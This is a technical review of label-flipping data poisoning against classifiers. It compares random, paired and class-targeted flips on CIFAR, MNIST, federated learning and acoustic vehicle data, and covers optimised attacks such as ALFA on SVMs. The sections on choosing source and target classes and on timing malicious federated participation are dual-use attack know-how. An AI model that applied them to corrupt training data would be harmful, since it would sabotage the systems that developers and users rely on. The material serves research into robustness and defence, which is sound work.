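*BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the best accuracy at any epoch and the average over the last ten epochs for an 18-layer residual network (one whose layers add their output to their input). Its asymmetric setting appears to be the five-class one, because the network ended at 77.0% accuracy with a nominal 40% flip rate, compared with 64.8% for 40% random flips. The best-epoch figures are somewhat optimistic, since finding the best epoch requires correct test labels, which a developer with corrupted data may not have.

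The table combines these results with those of Han and colleagues, who used the nine-layer networks, and those of *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. The rows with a clean accuracy come from the latter paper, which lists one accuracy per setting, shown in the last column. All figures are overall accuracies in percent, from ordinary training.

| Dataset and network | Pattern and nominal rate | Labels changed | Best accuracy | Final or only accuracy |
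|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers | Random 20% | 20% | – | 94.1 |
| | Random 50% | 50% | – | 66.1 |
| | Paired 45% | 45% | – | 56.5 |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers (97.9 without flips) | Random 20% | 20% | – | 96.9 |
| | Paired in five classes, 20% | about 10% | – | 97.5 |
| | Paired in five classes, 60% | about 30% | – | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | Random 20% | 20% | – | 76.3 |
| | Random 50% | 50% | – | 48.9 |
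| | Paired 45% | 45% | – | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | Random 20% | 20% | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| | Random 40% | 40% | 79.9 | 64.8 |
| | Random 60% | 60% | 69.8 | 41.4 |
| | Random 80% | 80% | 43.0 | 17.2 |
| | Paired in five classes, 20% | about 10% | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| | Paired in five classes, 40% | about 20% | 85.2 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers (90.1 without flips) | Random 20% | 20% | – | 86.6 |
| | Paired in five classes, 20% | 10% | – | 89.0 |
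| | Paired in five classes, 60% | 30% | – | 53.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 9 layers | Random 20% | 20% | – | 47.6 |
| | Random 50% | 50% | – | 25.2 |
| | Paired 45% | 45% | – | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 44 layers (68.5 without flips) | Random 20% | 20% | – | 57.9 |
| | Paired 20% | 20% | – | 63.5 |
| | Paired 60% | 60% | – | 17.1 |

Comparing flip patterns at the same nominal rate can be misleading. With the 18-layer network, paired flips at a nominal 40% changed only half as many labels as random flips did, and final accuracy was 12 points higher. Compared with 20% random flips, which changed about the same number of labels, the paired flips gave the same best accuracy but a final accuracy 5.5 points lower.

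The fairest comparison in the table is on CIFAR-100 at 20%, where both patterns affect every class and change the same number of labels. Random flips lowered accuracy by 10.6 points and paired flips by 5.0. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is in the same direction as in the nine-layer result on CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that a paired label still narrows the true class down to two candidates, whereas a random wrong label gives almost no information about it. Paired flips can therefore reduce overall accuracy less than random flips when the flip rate is well below the 50% limit.

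Beyond the limit, the damage per flip rises sharply. In the 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, changing 10% of all labels by paired flips lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, or about 0.1 points for each percent of labels changed. Changing 30% lowered it by 36.5 points, or about 1.2 points for each percent. At 30%, most labels in each of the five affected classes were wrong, although 70% of the labels in the whole dataset were still correct.

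### How a network memorises wrong labels

Suppose that a fifth of the dogs in a training set have the label "cat", scattered at random among the dogs. Early in training, the network gives all dog photographs much the same output. The lowest loss it can reach in this way comes from a probability of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", which gives an average loss of

0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 ≈ 0.50

At this stage the network still classifies nearly all test dogs correctly, because "dog" has the higher probability.

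To reduce the loss further, the network has to give the mislabelled dogs a different output from the rest. On features that all dogs share, such as the shape of a muzzle, the updates cancel because the correctly labelled 80% each lower the cat score by 0.2 and the mislabelled 20% each raise it by 0.8. But a mislabelled photograph also has details that few other photographs share, perhaps a red sofa or an odd camera angle. Hardly any correctly labelled images offset the updates on those details, so over many epochs the network learns to associate them with "cat".

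Once the network has fitted every training label in this way, its average training loss is close to zero. The wrong labels cause errors on new images, because the network classifies a test dog as a cat if it resembles a training dog that was mislabelled as one.

Han and colleagues saw this late decline on MNIST, where the accuracy of ordinary training first rose very high and then gradually fell. It still occurs in recent experiments. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) reports the best and last accuracies of a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 under nine combinations of noise type and rate. In all nine, ordinary training ended 1.8 to 28.8 points below its best epoch.

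Vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, can also memorise wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* tracked 2,000 wrongly labelled training images in a small vision transformer. After 40 epochs of training with asymmetric noise at a nominal rate of 40%, the model predicted the assigned wrong label for at least 99.3% of these images on CIFAR-10 and all of them on CIFAR-100.

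By then the loss was a poor guide to which labels were wrong. If one wrongly labelled and one correctly labelled CIFAR-100 image were picked at random, the wrongly labelled image had the higher loss only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These measurements are from training images, so they show that the model memorised the labels but not how much test accuracy it lost.

### Why accuracy approaches one minus the flip rate

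Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, work out what memorisation does to test accuracy. They start from a claim about networks with enough capacity to fit the noisy labels. Across many test images of class i, such a network makes each prediction as often as the corresponding label occurred among training images of that class:

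Pr(prediction is j | true class is i) = T_ij

Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment with dogs and cats fits this claim. They describe such a network as close to an optimal sampler, which draws a label at random in proportion to how common each label is. An optimal classifier would always choose the most common label.

The accuracy on correctly labelled test images follows directly. A prediction for an image of class i is correct when j = i, which happens with probability T_ii. Averaging over the classes gives

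clean accuracy = Σ_i Pr(true class is i) · T_ii = 1 − ε

This result depends only on the diagonal of the transition matrix, which is the same for random and paired flipping at the same rate. At a 40% flip rate, a network that reproduces the label shares would have 60% accuracy under both patterns, without the 15-point gap between them seen in a vote among 25 neighbours.

The result assumes that the network would make no mistakes without the flips. For harder datasets, multiplying by the clean accuracy a gives a rough correction, a(1 − ε). The 44-layer network had a clean accuracy of 68.5% on CIFAR-100, so a 20% flip rate should leave about 55%. Measured accuracy was 57.9% with random flips and 63.5% with paired flips, so the network had probably not fully reproduced the label shares, especially the paired ones.

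Chen and colleagues tested their claim by training a 110-layer network on half of a corrupted CIFAR-10 and testing it on the other half. With 70% random flips, the table of the network's predictions closely matched the transition matrix, even though the network had fitted only 58% of its training labels. The researchers had randomly mirrored and shifted the images during training, so the network rarely saw exactly the same picture twice. A network can therefore reproduce the label shares without fitting every wrong label. A smaller network trained for only 50 epochs did better than the formula predicted, as expected if memorisation takes time and capacity.

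The same paper shows how corrupted test labels can distort a comparison. If the test labels contain the same noise as the training labels, a prediction counts as correct whenever it matches the given label, even if that label is wrong. With c classes and a noise rate of ε, the expected score is (1 − ε)² + ε² under paired flipping and (1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1) under random flipping. With ten classes and 40% noise, the expected scores are 52% and about 38%, although accuracy on correct labels is 60% in both cases. A developer who tests a model on held-out data from the same corrupted source would wrongly conclude that paired flipping did less harm.

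### Checking the prediction against best and final scores

The random-flip results from Zhang and colleagues closely fit the prediction that final accuracy will be about one minus the flip rate. At flip rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the 18-layer network finished training on CIFAR-10 with accuracies of 82.6%, 64.8%, 41.4% and 17.2%. At the higher flip rates, its best epoch was much more accurate than its last, by 15 points at 40% and 28 points at 60%.

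The evidence for paired flips in every class is less direct because no row of the table gives both a best and a final score. Han and colleagues' final scores on CIFAR-10 are close to the predictions, at 49.5% for paired flips (predicted 55%) and 48.9% for random flips (predicted 50%). A vote among 25 neighbours would have put the two settings about 30 points apart. If the network behaved like such a vote earlier in training, most of the gap had closed by the end, but the table does not show the earlier gap.

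On MNIST the gap did not close. Accuracy with paired flips was close to the prediction (56.5% measured, 55% predicted), but accuracy with random flips was well above it, at 66.1% instead of 50% when half the labels were flipped and 94.1% instead of 80% when a fifth were. All three results lie between those of a vote with one neighbour and a vote with five. The five-neighbour vote would give 59% for the paired flips, 72% for random flips at 50%, and 98% for random flips at 20%. The network seems to have memorised some of the wrong labels while correct labels still outvoted others, and even a vote among five is more accurate with random flips than with paired ones.

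In the five-class results, with about 20% of labels changed, random and paired flips gave the same best accuracy in the 18-layer network, and a gap opened only later in training. The final scores, 82.6% and 77.0%, are both within three points of the predicted 80%. Late training can therefore widen a small gap as well as close a large one, because it moves accuracy under both patterns towards the same value, wherever it was before.

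At a nominal 60% noise in five classes, a vote would get almost every image from those classes wrong and leave about half the clean accuracy, or 49% on MNIST and 45% for the 32-layer network on CIFAR-10. A memorising network that reproduced the label shares would keep 70% of the clean accuracy, or 69% and 63%. The MNIST network scored 53.0%, close to the vote, and the CIFAR-10 network scored 53.6%, about midway between the two predictions. Memorisation would raise overall accuracy here, because a network that fits the minority of correct labels would correctly classify some test images that a vote would get wrong.

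Two methods that resist memorisation did worse with paired flips than with random flips. On CIFAR-100, where ordinary training did worse with random flips, Co-teaching scored 41.4% with random flips and 34.8% with paired flips. On CIFAR-10, the method in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer* scored 80.1% with random flips and 74.9% with paired flips. These results fit the idea that memorisation had hidden the greater difficulty of paired flips, but they aren't conclusive, because a method that tries to pick out wrong labels may simply be worse at finding paired ones.

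### Pretrained models

Many developers now start from a network that has learned general image features from other data. If they freeze those features and train only a small classifier on top, wrong labels cannot alter the features, which should make the wrong labels harder to memorise. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested this approach with the pretrained network DINOv2 on ISIC2019, a dataset of skin images. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for each class.

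The training method still determined which pattern did more harm. At a nominal noise rate of 40%, Co-teaching had a balanced accuracy of 50.5% under random noise and 35.1% under asymmetric noise, where it did significantly worse than ordinary training. CUFIT, a method based on agreement between predictions, had 51.9% under random noise and 56.7% under asymmetric noise. The pattern therefore still had an effect when the features were frozen. These figures aren't directly comparable with the CIFAR results, because the skin dataset's classes vary greatly in size and balanced accuracy gives each class the same weight.

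### Classical models on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) measured the effect of random flipping on three simpler models. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both score each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values but use different loss functions. The random forest combines the predictions of 100 decision trees.

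For each dataset they used 8,000 training images and 2,000 correctly labelled test images, keeping the classes in proportion. They picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random and gave each a randomly chosen incorrect label, so the stated rates are the actual shares of labels changed. They then retrained each model from scratch. The last three columns show the loss of overall accuracy in percentage points.

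| Dataset and model | Accuracy without flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
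| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The linear models lost between 1.9 and 7.1 points, while the forest never lost more than 0.75. The forest's smallest loss, 0.20 points, is four test images. With a single random seed, differences that small could easily be due to chance, which probably explains why the forest sometimes did better with more flips. The linear models' larger losses are harder to attribute to chance.

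The forest's resistance fits the neighbourhood account. Nakkiran and Bansal cite earlier work showing that a random forest is equivalent to a weighted average over nearby training examples, and scattered wrong labels have little effect on such an average. In a linear model, every training image affects the same few weights for each class, so a wrong label on one image can change the predictions for images that look quite different from it.

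Khan and Abusaqer measured only untargeted flipping, so their results cannot show a gap between random and patterned flips. Adding paired flips at the same rates might not reveal a gap in the forest either, because even 20% is far below the limit for paired flips.

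## Flipping one class into another

An attacker who relabels dogs as cats in CIFAR-10 leaves the labels of the other nine classes correct. The harm is therefore narrow and depends mainly on the share of dog images relabeled. A few thousand wrong labels would do little damage if scattered over the whole training set, but they can outnumber the correct labels in a single class.

### How the boundary between two classes moves

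Suppose that a share d of the training images most similar to a test image are dogs and the rest are cats. The attacker relabels a share w of all dogs, picked at random, as cats. The label "dog" then has a share d(1 − w) of the votes and "cat" has the rest, so in a large neighbourhood "dog" wins only if

d(1 − w) > 1/2, which means d > 1/[2(1 − w)]

Without flips, "dog" wins wherever more than half of the neighbours are dogs. If the attacker relabels 20% of the dogs, "dog" wins only where more than 62.5% of the neighbours are dogs, and at 40% only where more than 83% are. As the rate rises, the boundary moves gradually into the dogs' region, so the test dogs that look most like cats are misclassified first. At a within-class rate of 50%, the two labels tie even in a neighbourhood that contains only dogs. Well above that rate, the network should classify nearly all test dogs as cats.

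Neighbourhoods of trucks or ships contain no relabelled images, so the vote there does not change. Cat recall should rise a little, because a network trained on clean labels mistakes some test cats for dogs, and the extra "cat" labels nearby correct some of those mistakes.

The classes share most of a network's parameters, however, so wrong labels on dogs could also damage features that the network uses for trucks. This side effect was small in experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues. When about a tenth of the dogs were relabelled as cats, dog recall fell by 6.1 percentage points and cat recall rose by 3.0, while the changes for the eight other classes added up to less than 0.2 points. They tried five other pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and the total change outside the pair never exceeded 0.34 points.

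### 3,000 flips, spread out or concentrated

An attacker who flips 3,000 labels in CIFAR-10 changes 6% of the training set. Spread evenly across classes, the flips change 6% of the labels in each class. If the attacker instead relabels 3,000 of the 5,000 dogs as cats, the flips change 60% of the dog labels and none in the other classes.

The table gives predicted results, in percent, for a network that would have 90% recall in every class without flips. One row assumes a vote among 25 neighbours of the test image's own class, and the other assumes that the network has memorised the wrong labels and reproduces the label shares.

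| Assumption | Random flips: dog recall | Random flips: overall accuracy | Dog-to-cat flips: dog recall | Dog-to-cat flips: overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 25 neighbours | 90 | 90 | 14 | 82.4 |
| Memorised label shares | 84.6 | 84.6 | 36 | 84.6 |

With 60% of the dogs relabelled, "dog" wins about 15% of votes among 25 neighbours, and multiplying by the clean recall of 90% gives a dog recall of 14%. The other nine classes keep their 90%, so

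overall accuracy ≈ 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 14% ≈ 82.4%

Accuracy on dogs falls much further under the concentrated flips on either assumption. In a majority vote, the concentrated flips lower overall accuracy by 7.6 points and the scattered ones don't lower it at all, whereas in a network that reproduces the label shares, both lower it by 5.4 points. For the same number of flips, concentrating them should therefore do at least as much overall damage as scattering them.

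*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* provides a rough check. Flipping 60% of the labels in each of five CIFAR-10 classes lowered a 32-layer network's accuracy by 36.5 points, or 7.3 points per affected class, which is between the two predictions. The comparison is loose because the experiment relabelled cats as dogs as well as dogs as cats.

The flipped labels also make the network's "cat" answers less reliable, although cat recall does not measure this. If the vote prediction is right, the network would correctly label about 900 of 1,000 test cats, but it would also label as cats about 760 test dogs that it would otherwise have recognised. At most, about 54% of its "cat" answers would be right.

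### The most that one ruined class can cost

Overall accuracy is an average of the class recalls r_i, weighted by each class's share s_i of the test set:

overall accuracy = Σ_i s_i · r_i

If the flips lower only the source class's recall, from r to r′, overall accuracy falls by s(r − r′), where s is that class's share of the test set. Recall cannot fall below zero, so the loss is at most s · r, which is never more than s. The loss is therefore at most 10 points in CIFAR-10, or 9 if the class's clean recall was 90%, and at most 1 point in CIFAR-100. A larger loss means the attack has also damaged other classes.

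Random flipping has no such cap, so it can reduce overall accuracy more when the attacker can change many labels. A dog-to-cat attack on CIFAR-10 can flip at most 5,000 labels, 10% of the total, because the training set has only 5,000 dogs. An attacker who flips at random can change 20,000, which would lower the accuracy of a memorising network by 36 points if it scored 90% with clean labels. The 18-layer network of Zhang and colleagues ended at 64.8% after 40% random flips, compared with 87.3% after paired flips that changed about a tenth of the labels. That 22.5-point gap is more than twice the drop that losing one class could cause. But every class keeps a good part of its recall under random flipping at that rate, while the dog-to-cat attack can reduce recall for dogs to zero.

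Random flipping doesn't always exceed the cap, even with a large budget. In the 32-layer network, 20% random flips lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, much less than losing a whole class would. If correct labels still outweigh random ones, as they can when training stops early, ruining one class does more harm than random flipping until the random flip rate is very high.

### Source-to-target flipping in federated learning

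Tolpegin and colleagues divided each dataset evenly at random among 50 participants. In each of 200 rounds, the server sent the current network to five of them and averaged the parameters they returned after training. The share of malicious participants is roughly the within-class flip rate. The table gives the loss of source recall in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The second column gives how many of the 1,000 source test images the unpoisoned network assigned to the target class.

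| Source and target | Clean errors | 2% malicious | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, airplane to bird | 16 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10, automobile to truck | 56 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10, dog to cat | 200 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trouser to dress | 18 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
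| Fashion-MNIST, coat to shirt | 51 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 16.0 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 37.1 | 58.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirt to T-shirt | 118 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

The loss in dog recall stops at 69.2 points because recall had reached zero. With 30% malicious participants, the network still recognised 19.7% of test dogs after a loss of 49.5 points, so its clean recall must have been 69.2%. With 40% malicious participants, it recognised none, but overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3% to 74.4%. A developer who watched only overall accuracy could have missed the failure on dogs.

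That is also less than the cap, which is 6.9 points for a class with 69.2% recall. The other classes must have made up the 3-point difference. Most of that gain probably came from cats, because a network that never predicts "dog" cannot misclassify a cat as a dog.

Small numbers of attackers did less harm. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) cites these experiments as showing that recall on Fashion-MNIST falls by 10% when 4% of participants are malicious. Tolpegin and colleagues give that round figure in their text, but their table shows a loss of 7.2 points for coats and much smaller losses for the other two pairs.

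#### Why the damage exceeds the predictions

With 40% of dog labels flipped, a vote among 25 neighbours would keep about 85% of the clean recall on dogs, and a network that reproduced the label shares would keep 60%, but the federated network's recall on dogs fell to zero. Flipping 30% of airplane labels to bird lowered recall on airplanes by 48 points, although the clean network hardly ever mistook an airplane for a bird.

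This is partly because the mix of labels changes from round to round. With 15 attackers among 50 participants and five participants chosen per round, about 15% of rounds include at least three attackers, and another 15% include none. The last rounds matter most. Dog recall ended at 57.5% when the final round included at least one attacker, and at 73.1% when it included none. Averaged over the three pairs in each dataset, an attacker in the final round lowered source recall by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 points on Fashion-MNIST.

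Tolpegin and colleagues also varied the timing of the attack. When the attackers took part only in the first 75 rounds, the network recovered to about the same final recall as without poisoning. When they joined only later, source recall dropped sharply in rounds with many attackers and recovered once fewer were chosen. Adding three or four attackers from one round to the next could cut source recall by 40 to 60 points. In a fixed dataset, the network meets the same wrong labels in every epoch, so an average flip rate describes its training much better than it does when the number of attackers changes between rounds.

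Changes between rounds can't explain a recall of zero at 40%, though, because honest participants would still be the majority in about 69% of rounds. The server averages parameters rather than labels, which may matter. An attacker trains for a full pass on data in which every dog is labelled "cat", which changes the network a lot. Honest participants change it less, because it already classifies most of their dogs correctly. The attackers could then influence the average out of proportion to their number. The experiments did not test this explanation.

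#### Other federated results

On MNIST the same kind of attack seems much weaker. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) tested an attack in which malicious participants relabelled every 6 as 0. With 30% of participants malicious, overall accuracy fell from 98.73% to 98.11% when participants had similar data, and from 98.39% to 97.59% when they did not. Sixes make up about a tenth of the test set, so if they accounted for the whole loss, their recall fell by about 6 and 8 points respectively. It would have fallen by about 30 points if the model had memorised the wrong labels. The smaller drop is consistent with the model learning the majority label among similar images, because the digits are well separated and the correct label keeps its majority at a 30% flip rate.

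The share of malicious participants equals the flip rate only if the data are spread evenly. In one setting of *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022), each of 100 participants holds images of only one MNIST digit, and ten of them hold sevens. An attacker who controls five of those ten, or 5% of all participants, can relabel about half of the sevens.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PoiCGAN* that random flipping exposes attackers by lowering overall accuracy, so they use a single source class and a single target class. Their attack also generates altered images, so the reported drop of less than 8.87% in main-task accuracy does not measure the effect of label flipping alone.

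### Choosing the pair of classes

The boundary calculation suggests that an attacker should pick a target class that overlaps with the source.

Xie and colleagues describe an attack based on this idea. The attacker passes local training images through the current global network, averages the features of each class to find its centre, and picks the class whose centre is nearest to the source class's centre. This works only if the attacker's data resemble everyone else's. If they don't, the attacker tries each possible label on the source images and picks the one with the smallest gradient, since the network needs little change to fit it. The softmax gradient's upward push on the new label's score is 1 minus the probability the network already gives that label, so this method tends to pick the network's second choice.

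Another attack relabels images as rare classes. It worked best when the attacker held most of the rare examples. When honest participants held more of them, their updates erased the attack's effect. This is roughly what we would expect if training worked like a vote among labels, because a rare class has few correct labels to outnumber.

Tolpegin and colleagues found only mixed evidence that an attack is easier when the model already confuses the two classes. Of the CIFAR-10 pairs, dog-to-cat had the most errors before any poisoning, with 200, but it caused the largest loss at only two of the seven shares of malicious participants, 20% and 30%. Airplane-to-bird, with 16 errors, caused the largest loss at four. On Fashion-MNIST, shirt-to-T-shirt had the most errors before poisoning but never caused the largest loss. They conclude that an attacker may find it hard to identify the most vulnerable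 pair, and that errors before poisoning do not necessarily predict it.

However, points of recall may be the wrong unit for this comparison, because dogs had only 69.2 points to lose, while airplanes had about 82, judging by the runs that ended with an honest round. Dogs lost about 37% of their clean recall at a malicious share of 20%, compared with 17% for airplanes. At 30% the losses were about 72% and 59%, and at 40% they were 100% and 89%. By this measure, the easily confused pair was more vulnerable at every malicious share from 20% upwards, but not at every lower one.

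The three CIFAR-10 pairs also have three different source classes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the target from that of the source. Dogs may be harder to recognise than automobiles, whatever label they are given. A cleaner test would relabel the same dogs as cats in one run and as trucks in another.

### 48 trucks relabelled as cars

*Poisoned Acoustics* reports that relabeling 48 truck recordings as cars led to a 95.7% truck-to-car error rate with no loss of overall accuracy. The dataset contains about 9,600 clips of single vehicles, recorded at road junctions in Melbourne. The network receives each clip as a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, and assigns it to one of six classes.

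The paper's "success rate" is the poisoned network's source-to-target error rate, a measure that *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* also uses. It does not subtract the errors that a clean network already makes. Cars make up 84.4% of the clips, so a network that labeled every clip "car" would have about 84.4% accuracy and a 100% success rate, even without an attack. The network in the experiment reached 87.6% accuracy, only about 3 points more.

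The claim therefore depends on how often the clean network mistook trucks for cars. The results table lists this rate as "≈0%" with no confidence interval, though it gives one for the other rates. Several of the paper's other numbers are hard to reconcile with a rate near zero.

One is the unchanged accuracy. Trucks are about 2.7% of the clips, so if the clean network recognised nearly all of them and the poisoned one almost none, overall accuracy should have dropped by about 2.6 points. The paper's own estimate, based on a rounded share of 3%, is a loss of about 2.9 points, which it describes as smaller than the variation between training runs. Yet the reported accuracy did not change at all. Gains in other classes could have hidden the loss. The clean network could also have mistaken most trucks for something other than cars, such as buses. The flips would then have changed its wrong answers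 but removed few correct ones.

The success rate also did not rise with the number of flips. It was 95.7% with 48 flips, 94.9% with 96 and 95.7% with 192. The rate may have jumped from zero to its maximum somewhere below 48 flips, or the network may have classified most trucks as cars even when trained on clean labels. The 192 flips are also puzzling, because the training set held only about 182 trucks and the attack relabels only trucks.

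#### Could 48 flips be enough?

The attack changed 48 truck labels, about 26% of the 182 or so in the training set, as the paper says in its discussion. The share falls to one in six if the total is taken as 3% of all 9,600 clips, because that includes trucks outside the training set. The stated overall rate of 0.5% also counts clips outside the training set. The rate among training labels is closer to 0.7%, if the author split every class in the same proportion.

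Even 26% is well short of a majority. A network that reproduced the label shares would call about 26% of test trucks cars. In a vote, by the boundary formula, trucks must make up more than 1/(2 × 0.74), or about 68%, of a test truck's neighbours, compared with 50% before the flips. The attack should therefore change the answer only for test trucks whose neighbours were between 50% and 68% trucks. Nearly every test truck would have to fall in that range for the error rate to rise from zero to 95.7%.

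The paper attributes the result to there being too few correctly labelled trucks left for the network to learn what a truck sounds like. This is possible, since training on a rare class can fail abruptly, and the paper acknowledges that the small size of the class partly accounts for the result. But the attack left about 134 correctly labelled trucks. If 134 are too few and the original 182 are enough to separate trucks from cars almost perfectly, the network was very close to failure before the attack. Deleting the 48 trucks instead of relabelling them would show how much of the effect comes from the wrong labels. The sample is also small. The 94.87% success rate in the paper's second experiment fits 37 errors on 39 test trucks, and the main result averages only three training runs.

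Networks trained on unpoisoned labels can fail on trucks this badly. In *Improved Vehicle Sub-type Classification for Acoustic Traffic Monitoring*, Ashhad, Goenka and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a different collection, recorded in Germany, with 3,903 cars and 511 trucks. The networks recognised only 21% to 23% of test trucks, despite an overall accuracy of 93% to 94%. Human listeners mistook 61% of the trucks they heard for cars. Training on a more balanced selection of recordings raised truck recall to 84%, but car recall fell to 64%, and only 27% of the network's "truck" answers were right. The researchers attribute the confusion mainly to faint recordings, probably of trucks that passed far from the microphone.

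Those results show that trucks can be hard to tell from cars by sound, so it would be surprising if the clean Melbourne network almost never mistook trucks for cars. But they come from other recordings and networks, so they don't establish how often it did. Until someone publishes the clean network's predictions for the test trucks, the 95.7% is better read as the poisoned network's error rate than as the effect of 48 flips.

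## Flips chosen image by image

A transition matrix does not show which images in a class have wrong labels, but the choice of images can greatly change the harm. This effect is easiest to measure with two classes, because each example has only one possible wrong label. If chosen flips then do more damage than the same number of random ones, the difference must come from which examples the attacker picked, including how many came from each class.

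### Support vector machines

Early comparisons used SVMs on small two-class datasets. An SVM places its boundary so that the margin between the classes is as wide as possible, but tolerates some examples inside the margin or on the wrong side, at a cost. If y is an example's label (−1 or 1) and f(x) is the classifier's score, whose sign gives the predicted class, that cost is

max(0, 1 − y · f(x))

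This hinge loss is zero for an example well within the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily as the example moves further onto the wrong side. A linear SVM has a straight boundary. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel compares examples by distance, so its boundary can bend around small groups of examples.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) did a preliminary study of the problem in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*. According to Lu and colleagues, they tested random and adversarial flips on toy data with budgets of up to 40%, and the attacker needs only the training data.

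Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. The attacker wants the set of at most C flips that gives the highest value of

Σ loss(y, f′(x)), summed over the test examples

where f′ is the SVM trained on the flipped labels. Every set of flips produces a different f′, so an exact solution means retraining for every combination. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 flips among 300 examples. Xiao and colleagues tried an exhaustive search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month.

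They replaced this with an easier problem. If S′ is the training set after flipping, the attacker minimises

(loss of the poisoned SVM on S′) − (loss of the clean SVM on S′)

where the loss of the poisoned SVM includes its penalty for a narrow margin. A good flip is therefore one that the clean SVM would count as badly wrong but that an SVM trained on the flipped data can fit easily. A single flip deep inside a class fails the second test, because fitting it would distort the boundary. A group of flips that pull the boundary the same way can pass both.

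Their algorithm, ALFA, first records each example's hinge loss under the clean SVM for both possible labels. In each round, it gives the most weight to the flips that most reduce the difference above, within the budget, and then retrains the SVM with those weights. The weights usually settle after five to ten rounds, and the attacker then makes the flips with the highest weights.

Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with random flips and with two simpler rules. One rule flips the examples nearest the boundary, as a careless annotator might by getting the hard cases wrong. The other flips the examples furthest from the boundary, as a malicious annotator might by mislabeling the obvious ones.

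The first experiments used artificial points in a plane, with 100 training examples and 20 flips. ALFA raised the error rate of an RBF SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% where the true boundary was a straight line, and from 5.1% to 40.8% where it was a parabola. Twenty random flips hardly changed the error rate. Flipping the nearest examples did the least harm, and flipping the furthest did some harm but less than ALFA.

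The vote among neighbours gives a rough estimate of how much harm an attacker could do by choosing which labels to flip. When Drory and colleagues relabelled whole clusters of similar images, accuracy fell by about one point for each percent of labels flipped. But a wrong label needs only slightly more than half the votes to win, so an attacker who places flips carefully could corrupt almost 40% of the data with 20% wrong labels. ALFA raised the error rate by 29 and 36 points, which is more than flipping whole clusters would, but less than this limit. The comparison is loose because ALFA attacks SVMs, which do not classify by a simple vote.

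The gap was also large on ten real datasets, each with 200 training examples split equally between two classes. On many of them, 20 ALFA flips, or 10% of the labels, raised the RBF SVM's error rate to 50%, the same as guessing. When more flips were allowed, flipping the furthest examples pushed the error rate above 50% on three datasets. That is a poor result for an attacker, because a defender could get a useful classifier back by reversing every answer. ALFA avoided this because it accounts for how the flips will change the SVM.

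These training sets are very small. Xiao and colleagues found that the share of flips needed to reduce an RBF SVM to guessing rises with the size of the training set, although it stayed about the same for a linear SVM. Lu and colleagues found that two attacks that alter images of handwritten digits also weaken as the training set grows. The SVM results show that choosing which labels to flip can greatly increase the harm, but they probably overstate the effect on a dataset of 50,000 images.

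### An attacker who chooses again at every epoch

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested chosen flips on logistic regression with a more powerful attacker, who sees the model's current parameters and all the data. In each epoch, the attacker receives a random share k of the training examples and may flip a share b of their labels. The server then updates the model with the average gradient over all the examples. The labels return to their correct values, and the attacker chooses again in the next epoch.

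For two classes labelled 0 and 1, let α be the model's parameters and σ(α · x) its predicted probability of class 1. The gradient over N examples is

∇L = (1/N) Σ (σ(α · x_i) − y_i) x_i

and training moves the parameters in the direction −∇L. Let Δ be the update that correct labels would give. The attacker wants the actual update to point as far away from Δ as possible, and so minimises the inner product ⟨−∇L, Δ⟩. Changing a label affects only the y_i x_i part of the gradient, so this is the same as minimising

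Σ s_i y_i, where s_i = ⟨Δ, x_i⟩

over the examples that the attacker controls. The attacker wants the label 1 wherever s_i is negative and 0 wherever it is positive. If the budget doesn't cover all these changes, the attacker starts with the examples whose s_i is largest in size.

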